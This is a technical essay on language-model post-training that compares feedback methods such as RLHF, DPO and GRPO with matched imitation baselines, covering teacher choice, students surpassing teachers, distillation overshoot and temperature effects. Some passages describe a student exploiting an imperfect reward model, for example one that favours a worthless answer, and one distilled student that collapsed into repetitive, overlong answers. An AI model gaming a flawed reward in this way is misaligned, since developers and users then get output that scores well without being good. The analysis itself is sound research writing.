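With GLM-5.2 as the weak teacher and Qwen3.8-2.4T as the strong one, the headline gain is 4.7 points. The gain is 1.7 points over SFT on the stronger teacher's answers, and 1.8 with that teacher held fixed. Feedback scores higher in all three comparisons, but the standard error of a difference on this test is about 1.4 points, so only the 4.7-point gain is clearly more than chance. The order reverses on CL-bench Life, a companion test built on everyday material, where the GLM-taught student fell from 10.4 to 9.1 after reinforcement learning and ended 3.5 points below SFT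 on Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers.

Kimi-K3, the strongest of the three teachers, produced the weakest student, though only by a tenth of a point. Wu and colleagues think the length of the teacher's reasoning explains this. Kimi-K3 typically uses about 3,800 reasoning tokens per task, and Qwen3.8-2.4T about 7,900. Their students reasoned at similar lengths, about 4,100 and 7,600 tokens, but Kimi-K3's student did not learn the skill that makes short reasoning sufficient. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell and brushes off personal questions. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and overlooked the rule about personal questions. Qwen3.8-2.4T's student went through the rules one by one in 408 tokens and applied the one about personal questions.

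Three teachers are too few to establish the explanation, but the reinforcement learning runs give it some support. When the team penalised long reasoning, the student's median length fell to about 4,000 tokens and its score fell to 20.9, below the SFT checkpoint's 22.8. Length alone isn't enough, though, since a different reward raised the median above 14,000 tokens and the score was still 22.8.

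This complicates the rule that the baseline should use the strongest model as teacher. A developer who picked Kimi-K3 for its own score would have had a baseline of 19.7, and the GLM-taught model with feedback would have beaten it by 4.8 points instead of 1.7. It is safer to try each strong model in the pipeline as a teacher and keep the one whose student does best on validation data. The choice of teacher also affects other skills. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, GLM-5.2's student scored 55.7, slightly below the untrained model, while Qwen3.8-2.4T's student scored 71.7.

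The choice of teacher may matter less once the student also goes through reinforcement learning. In the table above, a gap of 3 points between two students shrinks to 0.1 after that step. When Abdelaziz and colleagues regenerated their training data with Qwen3-32B instead of Gemma-4-31B and repeated the reinforcement learning on two students, scores on two of their three tests moved by at most 1.4 points. On the third, BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests function calls over several turns, one student dropped from 29.0 to 22.6. The team treats this drop as noise. If so, the noise on that test is larger than the gains of 0.1, 0.9 and 3.7 points that three of their four models made there.

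### Stricter baselines

Even if a pipeline beats the matched demonstration baseline, its gain may come from something simpler than learning from preferences. Developers can test for this by comparing the pipeline with other forms of imitation.

| Baseline | How the student trains | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | It copies the better answer in each preference pair and never sees the other | Good answers produced the gain, and the contrast with bad ones added nothing |
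| SFT on filtered answers | It copies the best of several sampled answers, as chosen by a critic or a checking program | Selecting good answers was enough |
| On-policy distillation | It writes its own answers and moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's | Practice on its own outputs was enough |

SFT on preferred answers did badly for Zephyr and Olmo 3, where it lowered the student's scores. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found a case where it does almost as well as DPO, and they can explain why. The gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction of each update, is

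$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for pairs that the student ranks wrongly. When $\beta$ is small, $w$ stays close to one half for every pair. Now suppose the preferred answers come from a fixed source and the student writes new rejected answers as it trains. The student's probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ over its own answers is zero, and the rejected answers drop out of the average gradient. This leaves the SFT gradient on the preferred answers multiplied by $\beta/2$, plus a smaller correction that keeps the student near its starting checkpoint.

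One experiment used the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five candidate answers. A reward model chose the best answer to each prompt. SFT on the chosen answers raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.7% to 35.8%, while DPO, with the chosen answers preferred and the student's own answers rejected, raised it to 37.6%. With a smaller set of prompts, SFT and DPO reached 18.7% and 19.0%, respectively.

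The preferred answers here were probably much better than what the student could already write, which was not true for Olmo 3. That would explain why copying them worked. But this baseline still relies on a critic, because a reward model chose the answers. A tie between SFT and DPO shows that the student did not need the rejected answers, but testing whether the developer needed judgements would require SFT on unselected answers from the best source.

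*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested SFT on the student's own filtered answers. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to filter and transform a range of integers and then compute a single number, which a program can check. For SFT, it answered each of 100 prompts of mixed difficulty 192 times and then trained on its correct answers. For reinforcement learning with GRPO, it also wrote 19,200 answers to those prompts, but it wrote them in small batches as it trained and learned from the wrong answers too.

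On new problems, the untrained model scored 67.3%, SFT scored 69.6% and GRPO scored 78.8%. GRPO's lead over SFT was 8.4 points with easy prompts and 10.9 with prompts that the untrained model solved only sometimes. Chaudhry tried 27 SFT configurations across the three prompt sets but only one GRPO recipe, so poor tuning of the baseline is an unlikely explanation. GRPO's answers were also cut off at the length limit more often, and truncated answers counted as wrong. GRPO still led by at least 6 points when every truncated SFT answer was counted as correct. Random rewards cut GRPO's score to 47.7%, so the gain depended on a reward that tracks correctness.

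Selecting correct answers was therefore not enough in this experiment, but the SFT recipe was weak on hard prompts. They supplied only 595 of its 7,961 training answers because the student rarely solved them, and a cap on answers per prompt might have helped. Three rounds of SFT, each on answers from the latest student, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, although rerunning the evaluation on another machine could shift a score by up to 2.3. The experiment covers one task and one small model. Chaudhry also cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which filtered SFT came close to GRPO when the student wrote new answers at every iteration.

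On-policy distillation, the last stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super's training, is the most demanding of these baselines because, like reinforcement learning, it trains the student on the mistakes that it actually makes. A common form of the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If feedback beats this baseline, the student has learned something beyond how the teacher would have continued each of its answers. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Providers of closed models often don't supply them, which limits the baseline mostly to open teachers.

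*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a looser version that avoids this problem. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, solved mathematics problems using software tools. The student attempted the same problems and earned rewards for answering correctly, using the same set of tools as the teacher, and making no invalid tool calls. The paper compared this method with SFT on the teacher's solutions and with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

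Rewarding only correct answers beat SFT by 2.3 to 3.7 points on mathematics for the four students, averaged over ten runs. The full reward added another 2.3 to 3.2 points. The SFT baseline used the right teacher, since the pipeline included no stronger model. But the baseline was suspiciously weak, because training on answers from a teacher that scored 52.1 raised Qwen2.5 7B only from 21.3 to 22.5. It is therefore unclear how much of the lead came from a poor SFT recipe.

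### The same data as text to copy or as a reward

A developer can also give SFT and reinforcement learning the same demonstrations and change only how the student uses them. Wang and colleagues did this with 100,000 prompts and reference answers. In SFT, the student copied the references. In reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each prompt, and answers closer in meaning to the reference earned higher rewards. The team computed closeness from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

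On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 7B had a win rate of 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after reinforcement learning, and 30.7% after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The reward in the 26.3% run came from an embedding model that has only 33 million parameters and cannot write answers, so the student can't have learned a strong critic's writing through the reward. Anything it learned from a strong model had to come from the references, which SFT also used.

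Abdelaziz and colleagues compared SFT on about 13,500 examples, mostly conversations by the Gemma teacher, with reinforcement learning that scored outputs against the teacher's tool calls. Reinforcement learning did better in 11 of 12 comparisons across four students and three tests. In the exception, Qwen2.5 7B scored 22.5 on BFCL Multi-Turn after SFT and 16.8 after reinforcement learning.

The biggest gaps were on τ²-bench, where the model helps a simulated customer. SFT left three of the four students worse than before training. Qwen3-8B fell from 25.8 to 11.5 with SFT but rose to 29.3 with reinforcement learning. The team concludes that the data alone is not enough, but the 14-point drop could also mean that SFT ran for too long or at too high a learning rate. The team chose each model's learning rate for reinforcement learning from three candidates and describes no such search for SFT.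 Wang and colleagues likewise adjusted the learning rate for reinforcement learning by model family but used one rate for all SFT.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for abductive reasoning, inferring the most likely explanation for a set of facts. The SFT baseline was trained on synthetic written reasoning for the same pool of tasks. Outcome-based reinforcement learning beat this baseline on every held-out task for Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of 11 for a 7B model already trained in reasoning.

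These results are fairly consistent in direction, and they differ from what Sharma and colleagues found with GPT-4. Most of the newer experiments use tasks with a checkable outcome and let the student learn from its own fresh attempts, whereas the GPT-4 experiment relied mainly on a fixed set of preferences over general instructions. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Only Chaudhry's comparison clearly gave SFT the more thorough search, and it did not involve a stronger teacher.

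### Objections to the baseline

The cost argument is weaker when people supply the data, since judging answers is usually easier for them than writing them. A fair comparison then gives preferences and demonstrations the same budget rather than the same number of prompts. If a strong model can do the task, the developer could also use SFT on its answers, so the comparison should include that option whoever supplies the preferences.

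For some tasks, no available person or model can reliably write a demonstration, though a program may be able to recognise a solution. The best remaining baseline is then SFT on the student's own filtered answers, which may be easy to beat. On the hardest third of Chaudhry's problems, the untrained model solved 29.0%, the SFT students between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO students between 40.7% and 58.0%. But an unreliable teacher can still be useful. Kimi-K3 fails nearly three quarters of CL-bench, and copying it still raised the student's score by 6 points.

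A more serious problem is that the score may not measure what the feedback was meant to improve. Developers often use RLHF to make a model safer or more honest, and a test of general quality can miss differences in those traits. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, SFT on the best answers and DPO on those answers paired with the worst ones scored within a point of each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 (35.8% and 36.5%). On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, DPO scored 62.2 and SFT scored 57.1. Rare failures are even easier to miss, because a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand prompts will, on average, do so less than once in a test of 805 prompts.

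This is a reason to measure safety and honesty in both models. The matched baseline is just as useful here, because a teacher that declines dangerous requests and admits uncertainty demonstrates both behaviours, and SFT may pass some of that on. Feedback also doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised their student's CL-bench score but made the student slightly more likely to break requirements against inventing facts. It also lowered the student's score on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles, from 63.8 to 51.8.

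## What imitation alone can achieve

If a student trained only to copy its teacher could at best equal it, a student that beat its teacher after feedback training would owe the difference to the feedback. Researchers in imitation learning seldom aim to surpass the expert, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025).

Student models have beaten their teachers without any reward or preference data, by averaging out the teachers' mistakes or by keeping strengths that the teachers lack. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B's lead over Qwen3 32B on AIME 2025 therefore doesn't show, on its own, that feedback caused it.

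### How a copy can beat its experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. Suppose that $k$ experts answer prompts, with a randomly chosen expert answering each one. Let $f_i(y\mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A student with unlimited data that minimises the SFT loss perfectly ends up with the average of the experts:

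$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Let $R(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that $f$ gives on a test. The student "transcends" its experts if it scores higher than the best of them, that is, if $R(\text{student})>\max_i R(f_i)$.

A student that copies its experts perfectly cannot outscore the best of them if it samples with exactly the probabilities it learned. Average quality is linear in those probabilities, so the student's score $R(\bar f)$ is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the highest one. The student therefore matches the expert if there is only one, and scores below the best of several if any of the others are weaker.

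The sampling temperature $\tau$ changes this. In the usual form, the model raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities alone, while a temperature near 0 makes the model almost always choose its most probable option. That option is the one to which the experts together give the most weight, so low temperature acts as a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the winner of this vote scores better on average than the best expert, then the student beats that expert at every sufficiently low temperature. (A language model applies the temperature to each token, so the vote is over next tokens, not whole answers.)

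In an invented example, three experts answer a question with four options, of which A is correct. The first picks A 60% of the time and otherwise B, the second picks A 45% of the time and otherwise C, and the third picks A 30% of the time and otherwise D. A student imitating all three learns to give A 45%, and no wrong option more than about 23%. If all three experts picked B whenever they were wrong, the student would give B 55%.

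| Temperature | Student's accuracy if the experts' mistakes differ | Student's accuracy if they share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 40% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The student exceeds the best expert's 60% at a temperature of 0.5 when the experts make different mistakes, but lowering the temperature makes the student worse when they share a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues describe two situations in which the vote gives the correct answer. In one, a single expert knows the correct answer but sometimes picks an option at random. These errors are spread over all the options, so the correct answer stays the most probable, and a student answering at low temperature avoids the errors. A single teacher can therefore be enough. However, a teacher that is a language model can also answer at low temperature, which would remove the same errors. People can't do this, so a student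 can more easily outperform a noisy person than a noisy model.

In the other situation, each expert is always right on one kind of question and guesses on the rest. On any question, one expert puts all its weight on the correct answer while the others spread theirs, so the correct answer gets the most weight overall. The student scores higher than every expert as long as the test covers at least two kinds of question. Lowering the temperature would not help the experts here, because an expert that is guessing gives every answer the same weight.

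### The chess models

Chess offers a good test because ratings measure skill directly. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the Lichess server, written as strings of characters. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

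At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the first model closer to 1450. They surpassed the best players in their data only at low temperature, as the theory predicts. The ratings of the Stockfish opponents were uncertain by roughly 50 points, which is small compared with the first model's gain of 450 or more.

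The improvement came largely from a few positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of the blunders.

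The third model did not outperform the 1500-rated players in its data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. In common positions, moves varied least in the 1500 dataset and most in the 1000 dataset, with the 1300 dataset in between. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Better players presumably share more of their remaining mistakes, and a vote cannot correct shared mistakes.

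That explanation fits, but three models are too few to establish it. Both successful models ended near 1500, which may be about as well as a model of that size can play without being given the board position. The diversity measure also covers only positions that recur often, which leaves out most of the middle game.

Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperature removes errors. They say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, or of solutions that a human expert could not have found.

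### Combining what different experts know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two further routes using simulated experts who write about fictional people and places. This setup let the team control exactly which facts each expert knew.

An initial experiment confirmed the voting effect. A GPT-2 model trained on data from 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% correctly at temperature 0 but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1.

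The second route works even at temperature 1, because it drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt. Experts often write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text about their own field. On an even mix of questions each scores 50%, but a student that copies the text exactly scores 90%. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the student can beat both only if

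$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\big)\Big]>0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s average score on prompt $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ comes from $a$. In words, the better expert on a topic must tend to be the one who writes about it. In the experiments, models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects.

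Developers now deliberately train one model to imitate several teachers. Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, was trained to imitate different teachers for mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. A student that learned each subject well could outscore each of those teachers on a test covering all three subjects, without any feedback.

The third route is to combine facts held by different experts. If one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, a student might connect the two. Llama 3.2 1B answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, but it needed 80,000 training examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact, which splits the question into two easier ones. Combining facts goes beyond removing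 errors, though the student still only joins facts that were in its data. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Copying the teacher on the student's own attempts

All of these students learned from fixed demonstrations, which don't cover the situations that a student's own mistakes lead to. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) describes an older method, DAgger, that addresses this. It runs the student, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the student reached, adds those answers to the training data, and retrains the student.

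On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. It is still imitation, because the teacher's token probabilities don't show whether the student succeeded at the task. The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the student's score should approach the teacher's from below.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Teacher* that a student trained by imitation often outperforms its teacher. They trained two small models, each on the token probabilities of a much larger model from the same family. The tasks, all in text, were household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

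| Student and teacher | Test | Before training | Best checkpoint | End of training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, from Gemma-4-31B | ALFWorld | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| | WebShop | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| | ScienceWorld | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, from Qwen3.5-27B | ALFWorld | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| | WebShop | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| | ScienceWorld | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 42.4 |

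The Gemma student passed its teacher on ALFWorld by almost 14 points, then lost about two thirds of that lead. With 274 test tasks and three training runs, a lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the team used test results to pick the best checkpoints, which inflates their scores. Stopping when success on the training tasks first dipped would have selected the Gemma student's best checkpoint on ALFWorld, but it would have left the Qwen student at 79.8, just below its teacher.

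### Why the student overshoots

Zhong and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects of imitating the teacher. Imitation corrects the student's mistakes, but it also makes the student less likely to reach correct decisions that the teacher would rarely make. The corrections come faster at first, so for a while the student benefits from them while keeping its own strengths.

In one ALFWorld task, the Qwen student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. At first it gave "go to microwave" a probability of less than 0.0001. By the fifteenth update this had risen to 0.87, and the student completed the task. Over the same period, the probability of the correct action "heat apple" fell from 0.82 to 0.58, closer to the teacher's 0.076 but still high enough for the student to succeed.

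The erosion follows directly from the loss. This study used $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with the teacher's probabilities $q$ first and the student's $p$ second. If $z_v$ is the student's raw score for token $v$, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-q(v)$$

Training lowers a token's score whenever the student gives the token more probability than the teacher does, whether or not the token led to success.

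A simplified model with two decisions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a task requires both decisions to be right, and the teacher makes each correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds 69% of the time. The student starts at 99% on the first decision and 10% on the second, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. If training changes the second decision much faster than the first, the student soon reaches roughly 99% and 83%, and its success rate peaks at 82%. It then falls to the teacher's 69% as the first decision slowly declines. The imitation loss decreases throughout, so the decline can't be detected from the loss alone. The team chose the two speeds for illustration, but the model does show that the student can overshoot the teacher only if it starts out better at something.

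The ALFWorld data fit this account. At their peaks, both students solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16.0% and 4.7%. The students also still solved more than 93% of the tasks that their teachers usually solved. In the five updates after the Qwen student's peak, the average probability of successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12. Most of the later losses were on tasks where the teacher was unreliable.

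This tracing is retrospective, but an intervention supports it. The team removed the teacher's influence on an action when it was part of a successful attempt and the teacher rated it lower than the student did. Final success on ALFWorld rose from 73.7% to 87.0% for Gemma and from 80.7% to 87.8% for Qwen. The full method, which also stops the probability of these actions from dropping too far, reached 88.9% and 91.0%.

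### Separating imitation from rewards

That intervention goes beyond pure imitation because it requires information about which attempts succeeded. Several other methods that produce students better than their teachers also use more than the teacher's probabilities.

*Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. The method checks whether the student's final answers are correct, then gives more weight to the teacher's token-level corrections that seem likely to make correct answers more frequent. The student averaged 35.0 on five mathematics tests, compared with 34.1 for the teacher and 25.3 for a student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation. The student beat the teacher at only one of the five weighting strengths tried, and scored between 27.8 and 33.1 at the other four. The paper also reports scores from whichever checkpoint of each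 method did best on the test data, so the narrow win over the teacher is weak evidence. The improvement over ordinary distillation is more convincing because it appeared at all five strengths.

Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used no task reward in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*. They found that the teacher and student differed 3.5 times as much on style tokens, such as wording and formatting, as on mathematical ones. Much of ordinary distillation therefore consists of copying the teacher's style. Their method instead bases the size of each update on how far the student has already moved from its pretrained version, and uses the teacher only to decide which of those changes to reinforce. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 76.1 on six mathematics tests, against 73.8 for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. Four of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so the 2.3-point lead is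 suggestive at best.

It's debatable whether this counts as imitation. The method doesn't aim to make the student match the teacher, and it amplifies the student's earlier post-training, which may have passed on the results of someone else's feedback. The teacher still matters, because without its guidance every score fell to zero.

| Student and test | Method | Uses task success in training | Student's score | Teacher's score |
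|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, ALFWorld | Ordinary on-policy distillation, end of training | No | 73.7 | 68.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, ALFWorld | Full method of Zhong and colleagues | Yes | 88.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Ordinary on-policy distillation | No | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Method of Fang and colleagues | No | 76.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Ordinary on-policy distillation | No | 25.3 | 34.1 |
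| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | *Dr. OPD* | Yes | 35.0 | 34.1 |

With ordinary distillation, students outperformed their teachers in some of the multi-step environments, but these two students fell well short of theirs in mathematics. When the teacher was the student's own starting model after reinforcement learning, the student roughly matched it (55.6 against 55.2 for Qwen3-4B). The student copied the result of reinforcement learning without receiving any rewards itself.

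*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) suggests that some of the improvement from even ordinary distillation may not come from matching the teacher. In one experiment, students trained only on attempts where the teacher's signals were noisy improved about as fast as students trained on all attempts.

### When the teacher's preferences lead the student astray

On-policy distillation can also fail badly. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, explain this by treating the teacher as a reward model. With the student's probabilities first, as in the more common form of the loss, the quantity to be maximised for each token splits into two parts:

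$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_T(a)\big]+H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first part rewards the student for writing tokens $a$ to which the teacher assigns high probability, and the second, the entropy $H$, rewards it for spreading its own probability over more tokens. So the teacher in effect acts as a critic, and a model that writes good answers may still be bad at evaluating a weaker model's text.

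The team reproduced a known failure in which Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base to solve mathematics problems. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers hit the limit 2.1% of the time and showed no severe repetition. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but the teacher scored 19.6%.

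The problem was visible before training, when the team ranked the untrained student's answers by how favourably the teacher scored them. The top-scoring answers were unusually long and repetitive, and almost never correct. The teacher may have given them such high probability because the next token is easy to predict once a text starts repeating itself. *RISE* (2026) describes the general difficulty that, on unfamiliar text, the teacher's probabilities reflect how it would continue the text and give little indication of whether the student's reasoning is sound. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) likewise warns that sampling from the student can produce text on which the teacher's guidance is less useful.

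Two changes reduced the damage. Ignoring answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four contests from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the answers then contributed to training. Starting from a student already trained with SFT avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%. That student started out stronger, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the result still supports copying good demonstrations first.

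Where distillation worked, it seems to have made the student more reliable without extending what it could do. A 1.5-billion-parameter student distilled from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning rose from 20.9% to 37.1% on the same AIME problems. Cui and colleagues then looked for problems that only the trained student could solve. They drew up to 1,024 answers from the original student on the candidate problems, checked the solutions by hand, and found no such problems. More samples might have turned up more solutions from either model, but the pattern resembles the chess result, where the model could already produce the better moves and a lower temperature made it choose them more often.

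### Giving imitation its best temperature and checkpoint

Lowering the temperature can therefore produce a gain that looks like the result of feedback. Training on rewards tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, much as a lower temperature does. In the example with three experts, suppose feedback training taught the student always to choose A. At temperature 1, its accuracy would rise from 45% to 100%. But the original student also scores 100% at a temperature near 0, so lowering the temperature would produce the same gain on this question without any feedback.

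The effect can be large. The chess model trained only to imitate players rated up to 1000 exceeded its best demonstrators by more than 400 rating points, but only at low temperature. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved the reading-comprehension scores of several pretrained language models. The troubleshooting guide in Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) lists decoding among the first things to check when an evaluation result changes.

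A fair comparison tests the SFT baseline and the feedback-trained model at the same temperatures, length limit and number of samples. The developer then picks the best temperature for each model on validation data. If the developer can test only one setting, it should be one that suits the baseline. If the gap between the models shrinks sharply as the temperature falls, that suggests feedback mostly made the model more consistent. This may still be useful when a product needs varied answers and so can't run at a low temperature.

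Fang and colleagues used the same decoding settings for every model, including a temperature of 0.7. But early in one of their runs, the student trained with their method had about half the entropy of the one trained by ordinary distillation (0.158 against 0.314). Some of its lead could come from this sharper distribution, and testing the ordinary student at lower temperatures would show how much. The effect may be small, because the evaluation excluded the least likely tokens.

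Testing whether a student has surpassed its teacher requires sampling both at the same temperature. A student sampled at temperature 0 may beat its teacher sampled at temperature 1 only because it avoids random errors that the teacher would also avoid at temperature 0.

Because of overshoot, the choice of checkpoint can also determine which method scores higher. A feedback method that scored 80% on ALFWorld would beat the Gemma student at the end of its distillation run (73.7%) but lose to the same student at its peak (82.8%). Choosing the student's checkpoint by task success uses some outcome information, but so does choosing the feedback-trained model's checkpoint that way.

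## How feedback can take a model past its demonstrations

SFT on demonstrations teaches a student which answers its teacher tends to write, but not which of those answers are better. Preferences and rewards supply that information, so the student can come to favour good answers that its teacher rarely gives.

Feedback can take a student model past its demonstrations only if the student already writes some answers that are better than them and the critic picks out those answers more often than chance. The critic does not have to be stronger than the student. Most of the evidence comes from experiments without a matched demonstration baseline, so it is better evidence of how feedback can add to imitation than of how often feedback beats imitating the best available teacher.

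### The student must already write some better answers

Sharma and colleagues built a simulation to explain why copying GPT-4 had done so well. It treats writing an answer as a bandit problem, a single choice among 100 actions that each have a fixed true reward. The teacher's choices centre on about the 80th percentile of reward, and the weak student's on about the 40th.

For SFT, the team fitted a policy to 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For feedback training, it drew 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labelled them using the true reward and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model. It then calculated the exact solution of the RLHF objective,

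$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_s(a)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(a)/\beta\big),\qquad \beta=0.1$$

where $\pi_s(a)$ is the student's starting probability of action $a$ and $r_\phi(a)$ is the learned reward. The labels came from the true reward, and the calculation removed any difficulty with optimisation. Even so, copying the teacher earned a higher average reward. Feedback improved the student, but the student's pairs contained no actions good enough to take it past the teacher.

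An invented example with three answers shows how much the starting probabilities matter. The answers have rewards of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the teacher's average reward is 0.8. The first student below starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The formula multiplies these by $e^4$, $e^8$ and $e^9$, which gives about 49, 268 and 81. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 12%, 67% and 20%, for an average reward of about 0.77.

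| Starting probabilities of the answers worth 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 | Average reward before feedback | Average reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.441 | 0.771 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.445 | 0.835 |

The two students are almost equally good before training, but only one surpasses the teacher. If the worst answer starts with a probability of 90%, the best answer must start with at least 2.4% for the student to reach 0.8. A student that never gives the best answer cannot exceed 0.8, however long it trains on its own answers.

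With a smaller $\beta$, training can raise the probability of rare answers further. At $\beta=0.05$, the first student would reach 0.844. But a smaller $\beta$ also magnifies errors in the reward model. Suppose the student writes a fourth, worthless answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1.2 because it was trained on few similar answers. After training, the student would give that answer 29% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta=0.05$. Sharma and colleagues also warn that a policy can exploit an imperfect learned reward as $\beta$ falls.

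The developer also has to sample enough answers to find the good ones. A good answer with a 1% chance of being sampled appears in about 2% of pairs, but in about 22% of batches of 25. This is one reason to start from a good SFT checkpoint, which makes strong answers more common.

How much feedback can then add depends on how varied the demonstrations were. Suppose the teacher gives the three answers with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which also averages 0.8. Feedback would raise a perfect copy of this teacher to 0.868. Lowering the copy's temperature would not do this, because at a temperature near 0 it would always give its most common answer, worth 0.8. Feedback can favour a better answer that the teacher gives less often. But if the teacher always gives the answer worth 0.8, a perfect copy never gives a better one for feedback to reinforce.

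Sharma and colleagues accept that feedback could outperform SFT in their bandit if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile. They also point out that the choice of test matters, because the SFT policy spreads its choices more widely than the feedback-trained one. A single terrible answer can greatly lower an average reward, but on a win-rate test it counts the same as any other loss.

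### Judging can be easier than writing

A student that sometimes writes better answers still needs a way to recognise them. In RLHF the reward model does this. Studies from universities, companies and open-source developers have repeatedly found that training on fresh answers scored by a reward model works better than DPO, which trains the student directly on the recorded preference pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain why this is puzzling. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from those pairs, so its labels on the student's new answers add no new human judgements. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source, DPO should lose nothing by training on the pairs directly.

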